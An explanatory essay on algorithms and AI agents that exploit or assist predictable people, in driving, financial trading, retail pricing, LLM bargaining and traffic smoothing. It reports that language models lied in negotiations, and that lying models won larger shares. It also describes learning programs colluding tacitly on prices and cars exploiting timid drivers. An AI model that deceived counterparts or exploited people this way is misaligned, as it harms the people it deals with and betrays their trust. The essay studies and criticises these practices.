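The researchers tested this with eight drivers, who either watched the road or played a game on a phone. The car identified the driver's state more accurately by probing than by only observing. It backed off when a driver turned out to be distracted, but some probes brought it dangerously close to the other car, and a few ended in collisions in the simulator. Probing is most useful when the driver might not be looking, but it is also most dangerous then.

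Probing can also help the other driver. In one simulation, the car tested whether a person intended to change lanes. It slowed down and moved over slightly, then observed whether they took the space. The person completed the merge sooner, although the car got no reward for helping.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes a car that first probes a driver and then influences what they do. A simulated driver who prefers to travel at 25 metres per second is stuck behind the car at about 20. After 50 seconds, a car that only observes estimates the driver's preferred speed at 19.86, because it doesn't account for the driver being stuck. The probing car's estimate is 23.56. It then slows down to block the driver beside a wide gap in the faster lane, and the driver moves over.

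The aim is to help, but the driver sees only a car slowing down in front of them for no apparent reason. In another simulation, the car changes lanes first and then slows to open a gap for the person behind. They can ignore the gap, whereas blocking makes their current lane worse until they leave it.

Other researchers want to steer drivers for the benefit of traffic as a whole. Self-driving cars can follow one another closely in a group called a platoon, but human-driven cars often separate them. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, used Sadigh and colleagues' planner to make drivers change lanes or speed so that platoons could form. If L is the length of a car, h the normal gap, k the shorter gap within a platoon and α the share of machines, each car on average takes up

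L + α²k + (1 − α²)h metres in random order

L + αk + (1 − α)h metres if all the self-driving cars are together

If cars are 5 metres long, the gaps are 30 and 10 metres, and half the cars drive themselves, each car takes up an average of 30 metres of lane before the reordering and 25 metres after it. A single lane can therefore hold 20% more cars.

Much of this gain is available without blocking anyone. Lazar and colleagues calculate that once the self-driving cars are in the best lanes, reordering on a three-lane road can add at most 20%, and at most about 6% with the gaps above. A city could sort cars into lanes openly, with signs and reserved lanes. Blocking individual drivers for the last few per cent is hard to justify, especially as the evidence comes from theory and simulation.

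Prices are another open way to influence people. *The Green Choice* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2019) considers a ride service that offers slower routes at lower prices so that traffic spreads out. The service predicts choices with the same exponential formula, taking each option's reward to be minus a weighted sum of travel time and price. Customers can see what each option involves and can turn them all down. The service must also offer everybody the same prices, which stops it from charging more to people it knows are in a hurry. This safeguard is easily lost, though, because one way the paper suggests learning people's preferences is to suspend the rule for some customers and make them special offers.

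### When it pays to be easy to read

*When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) shows that being unpredictable can backfire for an agent that exploits predictable people, if those people have to learn its habits from experience. For example, a car with the right of way approaches a pedestrian at the kerb. The first number in each cell is the car's payoff and the second is the pedestrian's.

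| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Car stops** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Car goes** | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

A pedestrian who steps out always gets a payoff of 1, because the car makes an emergency stop if it has to. If the car stops with probability p, waiting is worth 2p on average, so the pedestrian waits when p is above one half. If everyone knows the car's policy, the car should therefore stop just over half the time, which earns it about 1 on average. The pedestrian then gets barely more from waiting than from stepping out.

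Now suppose that the pedestrian has seen the car only once and expects it to do the same again. About half the time they saw it go, so they step out. The car's average payoff at this second meeting is

(1 − p) · (10p − 8)

which is −1.5 when p is close to one half. A car that always stops gets 0, and one that stops nine times in ten gets 0.1. The loss from being hard to read shrinks as people gain experience, at a rate of roughly one over the square root of the number of meetings. Karabag and colleagues also had people drive alongside a self-driving car in a simulator, where less random strategies earned the car more.

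The pedestrian also gains, since waiting is worth 1.8 when the car stops nine times in ten. So a company has a selfish reason to make its cars consistent. But a consistent car isn't necessarily fair. In the earlier crossing game, one car always edged out first, and everyone else had to wait for it because they could predict that it would.

### Telling anticipation from exploitation

Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's behaviour influential if it earns the robot more than its original behaviour would and the person acts differently as a result. By this definition, a car influences people both when it cuts in front of someone and when it creeps forward at a four-way stop to claim a turn that is rightfully its own. The definition does not depend on whether the person ends up worse off.

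Predicting people turns into taking advantage of them when they lose more than they would under the local convention. Some delay is normal, because every car on a road delays somebody. A driver who waits while another car takes its proper turn loses nothing they were entitled to, but they do if the car cuts in and makes them brake.

**Would the person object on learning what the car was doing?** This question helps when the car's reason matters. Most drivers would forgive a car for cutting in if they learned it was rushing a passenger to hospital. But people also object to things they have no right to avoid. Sagheb and colleagues give the example of a car that pulls in front of an aggressive driver to slow them to a safe speed. The driver would object, but has no right to keep speeding. So it is better to ask whether people would accept the policy if every car followed it, including the ones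 they ride in.

**Does it work only because the person makes a mistake?** A car that feints towards a lane to make a driver brake unnecessarily is relying on a false belief, much as spoofing does in financial markets. This criterion identifies such tricks, but it doesn't cover threats. In Sadigh and colleagues' planner, the driver responds perfectly rationally and brakes because the alternative is a crash, so cutting in works best on someone who makes no mistakes. Predicting a mistake is also often considerate, as when a car leaves extra room for a driver who is on the phone.

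The three work fairly well together, though none is enough alone. A car takes advantage of someone if it gains by making them lose more than the convention requires, and either they could reasonably object to the policy or the policy depends on their mistake. The table applies this to some of the cases above.

| What the car does | Extra cost to the person? | Reasonable objection? | Depends on a mistake? | Exploitation? |
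|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges into an adequate gap | No | No | No | No |
| Cuts in to save itself 4 seconds | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Feints to make a driver brake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edges over to check attention, then backs off | Slight | Probably not | No | No |
| Blocks a driver to form a platoon | Yes | Probably | Often | Probably |
| Offers everyone a cheaper, slower route | No | No | No | No |

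Blocking a driver for their own good, as in Wang and colleagues' simulation, is hard to classify. The car isn't exploiting the driver, because it takes nothing for itself, but it overrides their choice without telling them. A car that punishes pushy drivers is also hard to classify, because it makes them worse off but does so openly and in response to a breach.

The hardest case is the timid driver. A car that probes other drivers' reactions can learn who brakes most readily and then choose to merge in front of them. These drivers aren't making a mistake, and each merge may delay them by only a few seconds. But they would lose time repeatedly because they drive carefully, and few people would accept that as a general policy. A designer could prevent this by letting the car use what it learns about a driver's caution to leave more room, but not to choose whom to cut in front of.

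## What happens when algorithms trade against predictable people?

Programs in financial markets have profited from other traders' habits for decades, so lawmakers have had time to decide which methods to forbid. Researchers have also been able to measure some of the losses because they are in money, whereas nobody adds up the few seconds each timid driver loses when a car merges in front of them.

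Most exchanges run an order book, a list of the prices at which traders are willing to buy and sell. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is 99.98 and the lowest offer to sell is 100.00. The 0.02 gap between them is called the spread. Anyone who wants to trade at once pays 100.00 or receives 99.98, and anyone willing to wait can add their own order to the book. Firms called market makers keep orders on both sides of the book and earn the spread from impatient buyers and sellers. The exchange fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest.

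### Three ways to profit from other traders' habits

An order stays in the book until someone trades with it or its owner cancels it, so it can go out of date. Suppose news lifts the value of the share to 100.10. For a moment, somebody's offer to sell at 100.00 is still there, and the fastest program can buy it and gain 0.10 a share. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping. The news is usually just a price change elsewhere, such as the same share moving on another exchange.

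Large investors have a different weakness. A pension fund that wants 100,000 shares would push the price up if it tried to buy them all at once, so it might buy 1,000 a minute instead. In a practice called order anticipation, a program that detects the pattern can buy 20,000 shares at 100.00, wait while the fund's purchases lift the price to 100.05, and sell to the fund at a profit of 1,000. The fund can make the pattern harder to detect by varying the size and timing of its orders.

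Spoofing goes further because the spoofer creates the pattern that others respond to. A trader who wants to buy cheaply places a small order to buy at 99.98 and then several huge orders to sell at slightly higher prices. Other traders see what looks like a rush to sell and lower their prices. The spoofer buys at 99.98 and cancels the huge orders before anyone can accept them.

The first two methods are generally lawful, but spoofing is a crime. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Traders may still cancel orders they placed in good faith, as market makers constantly do when prices change. In 2015, in the first criminal trial under the ban, a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, whose program placed large orders and withdrew them within a fraction of a second. Order anticipation is lawful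 if the program uses information that anyone could see. A broker who buys ahead of a client's order is front-running, which is illegal even if the trades look identical, because the client disclosed the order in confidence.

The law therefore penalises deception and broken trust, but not speed. A practical reason is that a ban on reacting quickly to public news would need a definition of "too quickly", and it would reward whoever came closest to the limit. But this distinction has little to do with who loses or how much. A seller whose order goes stale loses 0.10 a share even though nobody lied. Spoofing clearly counts as exploitation under the criteria applied to cars earlier, while the other two are open to argument.

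### What speed races cost investors

Until recently nobody knew how much money sniping involved, because order books record only the winner of each race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) avoided this problem by using records of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. Several near-simultaneous attempts at the same order, some of them failures, indicate a race. The data covered the 350 largest UK shares over 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and included 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

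Each of the 100 largest shares had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A blink lasts at least 10,000 times as long, so no person can take part. In about 4% of races, the winning message had reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's, because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of the volume traded in these shares.

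Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the trading that picked off other people's orders but had posted only 42% of the orders picked off, so on balance the fastest firms were taking from slower ones.

Ordinary investors also pay, through the spread between buying and selling prices. Suppose a share is worth 99.99 and a market maker offers to buy at 99.98 and sell at 100.00, so it earns 0.01 on each ordinary trade. On average, after every ten ordinary trades, news raises the share's value to 100.10 and a faster firm buys at 100.00 before the market maker can update its price. The market maker loses 0.10, which is all it earned on the ten trades. If faster firms didn't trade against its outdated prices, it could offer a narrower spread and still break even.

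Aquilina and colleagues put this cost at about half a basis point, or 0.005% of the value of trades outside races. That is 50p on a £10,000 purchase, which few investors would notice. But the full cost of trading immediately was only about three basis points, and eliminating the races would cut it by 17%. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake worldwide, although that figure extrapolates from nine weeks of trading in London.

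### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, where a large investor was using a program to sell contracts. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of every E-mini transaction on that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders, the fastest and most active firms, kept the same trading pattern as prices fell.

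In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the fast traders did not trigger the crash, but that their responses to the unusually heavy selling made prices more volatile. These firms hold few contracts and quickly resell whatever they buy, which helps other people trade on a normal day. On May 6 there were too few other buyers, so the firms passed the same contracts back and forth.

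According to the regulators' report on the crash, the investor's program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When the fast firms began trading with one another, volume rose, so the program sold faster. The program's rule and the fast firms' rule were both reasonable when other people were around to buy, but neither covered what to do if those buyers disappeared.

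### People and programs in laboratory markets

In real markets, researchers can rarely tell how much of a program's profit comes at people's expense, because nobody knows what each trader thought a share was worth. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets these values. For example, the experimenter might tell a buyer that an item is worth 120 to them and tell a seller that it costs them 80. A trade at 95 then earns the buyer 25 and the seller 15.

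Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001) had people and software agents trade together in a market of this kind, with a live order book. The agents consistently made significantly larger gains than the people did. This surprised the researchers, because in earlier experiments, markets made up only of people or only of agents had come close to the largest possible total gain. Those markets had also settled at the price that balances supply and demand, whereas the mixed market kept trading far from it. Good results in separate tests therefore did not predict what would happen when people and agents traded with each other. De Luca and Cliff later repeated the contest with newer agents in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, and the agents again outperformed the people.

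People may also trade differently merely because they expect algorithms in the market. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, studied bubbles, in which traders push an asset's price far above its value. They changed only what participants expected, to separate people's reactions from algorithms' effect on prices. Bubbles were clearly smaller when people expected algorithms. *Interaction of Human and Artificial Agents on Double Auction Markets* also found that telling people about software agents made their trading more efficient, although the agents themselves did not necessarily improve the market.

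One explanation is that people expect a machine to be harder to fool. A bubble keeps growing only while buyers believe that somebody else will pay even more, and a program seems unlikely to. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found some support for this in a different game, where each player picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, say half. If everyone expects an average of 50, the best choice is 25. If everyone works that out, it is 12.5, and so on down to zero. More people chose zero against language models than against other people, and most of those who did said they expected the models to follow this reasoning to zero. The effect on bubbles is less certain, because later experimenters who announced that robots might be present found no change in how well prices matched value.

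Experimenters controlled the programs in most of these studies. In *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024), participants chose robots and could start, stop or replace them while still trading by hand. The University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets* reports that bubbles were as large and as frequent as without robots. In the early rounds, spreads were wider and prices sometimes crashed or surged, while sessions with only manual trading had no such crashes or surges. So it probably matters who controls the algorithms and how much practice those people have had, as well as whether algorithms are present.

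### When sellers' programs stop competing

A trading program can profit from people because they are predictable. In shops and petrol stations, a program can also raise prices by being predictable itself. Suppose two petrol stations each earn 500 euros a day when both charge a high price and 300 when both charge a low one, while a station that undercuts the other earns 800 that day. One station's program uses tit-for-tat, which starts with the high price and then copies what the other station did the day before. Over four days, a rival that cuts its price and keeps it low earns 800 + 300 + 300 + 300 = 1,700 euros, while a rival that keeps its price high earns 2,000. A rival manager who understands the program therefore has good reason to keep the price high, and customers pay more as a result.

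In *Human-algorithm interaction*, Normann and Sternberg tested a many-player version of this rule. In laboratory markets with three sellers, prices were significantly higher when one seller was the algorithm than when all three were people. Telling people that an algorithm might be present made no significant difference. The firm with the algorithm earned less than its rivals. Tit-for-tat explains this fairly well, since it never undercuts first and reacts only after a rival has taken the extra profit. The firm could still earn more than it would in a market of people, so it might adopt the algorithm anyway. An earlier version of the study, *Hybrid collusion*, found no significant effect with four sellers.

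Normann and Sternberg's algorithm used a preprogrammed strategy. Werner (2025) used algorithms that learn to set prices by trial and error, and ran experiments with people in the same markets for comparison. In markets with two firms, prices stayed the same or rose as more firms used an algorithm. In markets with three, algorithms weakened competition only if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced.

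Evidence from real sellers comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Because stations do not announce that they have bought the software, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly. They found that most of the changes came at about the time the software spread. Stations that adopt early might differ from the others in ways that also affect their profits, so they used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at any one station.

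In their 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, rose by 9% after stations adopted the software, but only where a station had competitors. This suggests that the software weakened competition and did not just make stations more efficient, since a station with no rivals could already charge what it liked. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

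The results from the laboratory and from petrol stations seem to differ on whether one algorithm is enough to raise prices. The difference may be due to the programs. Normann and Sternberg chose a rule designed to reward high prices, and their participants saw its reactions round after round. A station manager who changes prices by hand may never notice how the station across the road responds. If that is right, the main danger in retail comes as the share of sellers using algorithms rises, and a regulator who studied the first few adopters would have found nothing wrong.

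Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, report something similar in a simulated financial market. Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at 100 is worth 110, and each lot either of them buys raises the price by 1. If they compete, each does best to buy 3⅓ lots, so the price rises to 106.67 and each earns about 11.1. If each buys only 2.5 lots, the price stops at 105 and each earns 12.5. This restraint is hard to sustain, though, because either speculator could earn 14.1 by secretly buying 3.75 lots.

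In the simulations, programs that learned by trial and error held back without any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. In the first, the programs respond to an unexpectedly large price rise by trading aggressively for a while, which makes it unprofitable for any one of them to stop holding back. This requires a market with little random trading to conceal aggressive trades, and many investors who trade without reacting to information. In the second, a program tries an aggressive trade, loses money by bad luck and gives up on such trades too soon. When all the programs learn this way, they all hold back, even without the threat of retaliation. Either way, the price stays further from 110, so everyone else learns less from it.

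In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair question about the law, because competition law mostly targets agreements between firms and there is none here. But the economic complaint remains, since a customer who pays a higher price loses the same amount whether or not the sellers spoke to each other. A better reason for caution is that Dou and colleagues' traders are simulated, and nobody has shown that trading programs in real financial markets behave this way.

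### Language models that bargain with people

Some companies now use AI agents to haggle. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions Walmart's chatbots, which negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, and a bargaining bot for customers of the fashion retailer ASOS.

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students who had just taken a negotiation course bargained with GPT-5, a 2025 model, over the price of a property. Over 68 sessions, GPT-5, as the buyer, took 60.3% of the gap between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. If those limits were 400,000 and 500,000, the price would be about 440,000. The students always played the seller, so some of GPT-5's advantage may have come from its role. In a second exercise, over a job offer with several terms, the students took 53.8% in 40 sessions, not significantly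 different from an even split. They had just been coached for that kind of negotiation, and there was more to gain from finding terms that suited both sides.

Haggling over price also seems to encourage deception. Zhu and colleagues had language models negotiate with one another and used other models to judge when they lied. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3% in negotiations over several terms and 50.4% in negotiations over price alone. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share. A buyer's agent that invents a cheaper quote from another seller is deceiving with words as a spoofer does with orders, and a human seller has even less chance of checking.

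Fu and colleagues found a milder result in Osaka, where 78 people divided 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4. The first player makes an offer. If the second refuses, they swap roles for a second round, then swap back for a third and final one. Each refusal reduces the first player's points to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%. If both cared only about points, the first player could claim all 100 in the third round, worth 36 after two reductions. To match that, the second player would have to offer 60 in round two and keep 40, worth 16 after one reduction. An agent that assumed people were purely selfish would therefore open by offering 16.

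GPT-5.4 offered 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers. The second player can never gain by refusing 40, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 to them in the next round. People still refused about 14% of the unequal offers they got from the AI, much as they did with human partners, so they would probably have reacted badly to an offer of 16. The AI's offers showed no sign that it was trying to take as much as the rules allowed. When people made the opening offer, they offered an average of 38.2 points to the AI and 41.7 to a person.

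Other conditions can favour the machine. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang in which people acting as retailers negotiated with language models acting as suppliers. Most results resembled those of negotiations between people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange formal offers but not chat, the models got higher wholesale prices.

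People also bargain harder against machines, as they did in the trust games described earlier. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 people played in groups of three, where any two could agree on how to split 12 points. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less, mostly because they got worse terms and partly because they were left out of deals. When a player faced one opponent of each kind, first offers averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

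Describing the AI as acting for a person did not clearly help in that game. In Osaka, people accepted more of an AI's unequal offers when its earnings could go to another participant (97.6% instead of 86.0%), but they did not offer it significantly more themselves. People who send an agent to bargain for them may therefore lose some of what its skill gains.

People may be unable to tell how well an AI agent has traded for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees, without human intervention once trading began. In some versions of the market, Anthropic secretly gave about half the participants a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model selling and $38 with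 the weaker one. Yet people rated deals by both models as equally fair, and of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, but a customer haggling with a shop's bot would probably have even less to compare the result with.

### Do algorithms make markets better anyway?

Defenders of algorithmic trading say it has made trading cheaper and prices more accurate, and they have good evidence for the first claim. Until the 1990s, people on trading floors handled most transactions. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move to electronic markets clearly lowered the cost of trading. A pension fund that pays a narrower spread on every trade may well save more than it loses when fast traders anticipate some of its orders.

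But most of that fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms have since gone from racing in thousandths of a second to racing in millionths, and the benefits of computers in general don't show that this extra speed was worth anything. Sniping does move prices to their new level sooner, but in London it was typically only 5 to 10 millionths of a second sooner than the next firm would have moved them, and it's hard to think of an investor who would make a better decision as a result. Advocates of fast trading would have a stronger case if they defended market makers, who also use algorithms and whose orders the snipers pick off. The same firms often do both, which makes it difficult to stop sniping by banning the firms that do it.

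Newer agents may not bring the old benefits either. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) replaced the people in classic market experiments with language models. Compared with markets of people, prices were slower to approach the level that balances supply and demand, or didn't approach it at all, so the gains from trade were smaller. A market that mixes people and agents could behave differently from either, as Das and colleagues found.

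### Changing the market instead of the agent

A firm that decided not to snipe would achieve very little, because a competitor would take the same order a few millionths of a second later. The races come from a convention that exchanges inherited from human traders, of handling orders one at a time as they arrive. It worked well when people shouted prices across a room and nobody could tell who had been a millionth of a second earlier. Computers apply it literally, so one firm still wins when they all see the news at the same moment.

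In a frequent batch auction, the exchange instead collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then carries them out together at a single price. If a share offered at 100.00 becomes worth 100.10, the seller has most of the interval to cancel the stale offer. If they don't, the fast firms have to outbid one another for the share, which drives the price to about 100.10, and the seller loses almost nothing. A head start of ten millionths of a second matters only if the news arrives in the last ten millionths of a second of the interval, which happens about one time in 10,000.

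A speed bump keeps the usual order book but adds a short delay. Delaying every message equally would leave the same firm in front, so the delay has to be selective. One version delays orders that would trade at once, but not cancellations, which gives market makers time to withdraw stale prices. Several exchanges in the United States and Britain have proposed various speed bumps. Critics usually object that the selective version lets market makers advertise prices and pull them when somebody tries to accept, which would hurt ordinary investors as well as snipers. Batch auctions avoid this because they treat all orders in the same interval alike.

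Neither remedy does much to prevent order anticipation, since a fund that buys 1,000 shares a minute is just as easy to spot in a series of auctions. Exchanges have a reason to resist both remedies, because they sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. Regulators would probably have to make any change, but they had not broadly agreed on the matter when Aquilina and colleagues wrote their paper.

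A much cruder change worked during the Flash Crash. According to the regulators' report, the exchange's systems automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, and the pause gave other buyers a chance to come back.

Time matters in retail pricing too, but there a slower market would help by protecting the firm that moves first. In the example of the two petrol stations, a price cut brought in an extra 300 euros because the rival took a day to match it. If the rival uses software that responds within minutes, a station gains almost nothing from cutting its price and has little reason to do so. A rule that fixed each station's price for a day would restore that incentive. But it could also make rivals' prices easier to follow, and none of the studies of pricing algorithms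 described here tested such a rule.

One proposal for bargaining is to add an agent that works for both sides. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which two people first negotiated an agreement. Each then talked to an AI system, which tried to find out what both of them wanted and drafted a new deal that they could adopt or reject. Such an agent learns even more about people than one that bargains against them, so whether they should confide in it depends on who else can see what they told it.

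## Can a few machines improve group results without changing human habits?

A batch auction changes the rules for every trader, but on a freeway, one car that follows the traffic ahead differently may be enough to help the drivers behind it. A common kind of traffic jam comes from the way people follow one another, so a few such cars can shrink the jam even though nobody else changes how they drive.

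### How a jam forms without an obstacle

Traffic jams sometimes form without a crash, roadworks or a lost lane. Engineers call these jams stop-and-go waves. One can begin when a driver slows a little, for example to let somebody change lanes. Say a car drops from 8 metres per second to 7, and the driver behind reacts one second late. By then the gap has shrunk by a metre. Slowing to 7 would only keep it from shrinking further, so the second driver has to go slower than 7 for a while to get the metre back. The third driver then reacts late to a bigger slowdown. If each driver slows by 10% more than the one ahead, the 22nd car behind the first has to stop completely.

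Cars leave the jam at the front while others join at the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) puts this speed at 10 to 20 kilometres an hour and describes waves that travelled as far as 50 kilometres. The flow of cars out of a wave can be up to 25% below the road's capacity.

Researchers in Japan showed that drivers alone can cause these waves, which appeared when people followed one another around a circular track with no junctions or lane changes. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the pattern in simulation, using a model of drivers fitted to recordings from one of those experiments. Keeping close to the car ahead makes sense for each driver, because somebody from another lane may fill an open gap. But when everyone does it, the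 gaps are too small to absorb a late reaction.

### A car that leaves a gap

A car can interrupt the wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic ahead. If the car in front alternates between 10 metres per second for ten seconds and 5 metres per second for ten seconds, a car behind it that holds a steady 7.5 metres per second falls 25 metres further back in the fast phase and regains them in the slow one. It covers the same distance in the same time without braking, so the drivers behind it see no changes in speed to overreact to.

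FollowerStopper, a program that controls a car's speed, applies this idea. It holds a target speed U when the gap ahead is safe, shifts towards the speed of the car in front as the gap shrinks, and stops the car when the gap is too short.

| Gap to the car ahead | Commanded speed |
|---|---|
| More than x₃ | U |
| Between x₂ and x₃ | v + (U − v) · (gap − x₂) / (x₃ − x₂) |
| Between x₁ and x₂ | v · (gap − x₁) / (x₂ − x₁) |
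| x₁ or less | 0 |

Here v is the lower of the leader's speed and U. When the car is not catching up with its leader, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres. When it is catching up, each threshold grows by the distance the car would need to lose the difference in speed. At a difference of 3 metres per second, the thresholds become 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres. With those thresholds, if U is 7.5 metres per second, the leader is driving at 4.5 metres per second and the gap is 12 metres, the rule gives a speed of about 5.8 metres per second.

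Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested the idea on a circular track 260 metres around. In each of three experiments, two with 21 cars and one with 22, they controlled the speed of one car. They let a wave build up before the control began, and recorded every car's fuel consumption. The table compares the first period of waves with the best period under control.

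| What set the controlled car's speed | Fuel use | Hard braking, per car per kilometre | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | 42.5% lower | from 8.58 to 0.12 | 14.1% higher |
| A trained human driver | 22.1% lower | from 9.50 to 2.27 | 9.8% higher |
| A program using its own average speed | 28.1% lower | from 9.66 to 2.47 | 2.5% lower |

FollowerStopper did best partly because an observer outside the car chose its target speed. At 6.5 metres per second, slightly fewer cars got round than when the wave was at its worst. At 7.5 the wave almost disappeared, and at 8, which was faster than the traffic could go, it came back. The program in the third run estimated the right speed itself, from its last 38 seconds of driving. It saved fuel but did not restore traffic flow, which was 2,160 cars an hour before the wave and 1,711 with the program running. Shen and colleagues leave whoever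 runs the system to decide how much throughput to give up for a smoother ride.

The human driver's result shows that the method does not depend on a machine's reflexes. That driver, one of the researchers, had practised holding a steady speed and ignoring the gap. When he resumed normal driving, the wave returned and fuel use rose to 21.6 litres per 100 kilometres, almost exactly its earlier level. The other drivers had not changed their habits, so the benefit lasted only while one car behaved differently.

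Stern and colleagues had told the other drivers to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" if a gap opened, to make it clearer that any smoothing came from the controlled car. But the instruction also strengthens the habit that produces waves, so the savings may be larger than they would be among drivers left to themselves. Nobody could overtake or change lanes, and each method had only one run of a few minutes. The waves on such tracks are also about a tenth as far apart as those on real freeways, according to Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*.

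### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a group of universities and carmakers tested the method on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*). They fitted 100 ordinary cars with software that took over the adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a set distance from the one ahead, while people still steered. A central computer combined commercial traffic data, which arrived about three minutes late, with reports that the cars sent every second. It used these to suggest a speed for each stretch of road, and each car's own software determined how closely to follow it. Along four miles of the route, 276 cameras tracked every vehicle.

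Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) report in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that most of the cars ran their normal cruise control on Monday, for comparison, and that bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. On Wednesday the central computer went offline for about ten minutes, and some cars misjudged their direction of travel. On Thursday the computer responded slowly or not at all. Friday was the only day when all 100 cars ran with these faults fixed.

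The larger problem is that nobody knows how traffic would have moved without the controlled cars. Traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison, and the weather was bad on the day without the fleet. Jang and colleagues therefore compared drivers close behind a controlled car with drivers further back. The closer drivers varied their speed less, and their estimated fuel consumption was lower.

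This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a measured saving. The researchers had no instruments in other people's cars, so they calculated fuel consumption from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration. Drivers close behind a controlled car were also going more slowly on average. A slower car can burn less fuel per second without burning less per mile, so some of the difference may not be a saving. Ji and colleagues list the field data as showing 12% to 16% less carbon dioxide, but that figure presumably depends on similar comparisons. Jang and colleagues report a 9% improvement in fuel economy from a simulation in which 4% of the cars were controlled and the traffic followed recordings from the same freeway.

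The clearest road evidence comes from a single car. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes one controlled Toyota driving through a traffic wave on the Wednesday morning. The variance of speed, or the average squared distance from the mean, was 19.6 among the vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead of the Toyota and 9.4 among those up to 400 metres behind it, a drop of 52%. The typical departure from the average speed was 4.4 metres per second ahead of the Toyota and 3.1 behind it. Over the same stretch, the wave continued through a lane with no controlled car.

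The effect faded with distance. Speeds began to swing again about 600 metres behind the Toyota, and over the full 1,400 metres behind it the variance was 5% higher than over the same distance ahead. If each vehicle takes up 30 metres of lane, 600 metres holds 20 of them, so a freeway would need roughly one controlled car in every 20. The organisers had expected only 1% to 3% of cars to be controlled, which would have left many drivers too far behind one to benefit. But one wave on one morning is not enough evidence for an exact figure.

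### Drivers who fill the gap

To drive steadily through a wave, a car needs a lot of empty road in front of it. If the car ahead stops for 20 seconds, a car following at a steady 10 metres per second needs 200 metres of spare room when the stop begins. Ji and colleagues say that some designs need as much as 320 metres. On a road with several lanes, other drivers are tempted to move into a gap that large. Earlier field tests found that drivers did cut in, and that impatient drivers tailgated the controlled car.

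Each driver who cuts in takes up some of the gap meant to absorb the wave, so the controlled car has to drop back again, as with the long safety distances discussed earlier. A close cut-in could also switch off the controller in Hayat and colleagues' Toyota, whose driver then had to restore a suitable gap manually before turning the controller back on.

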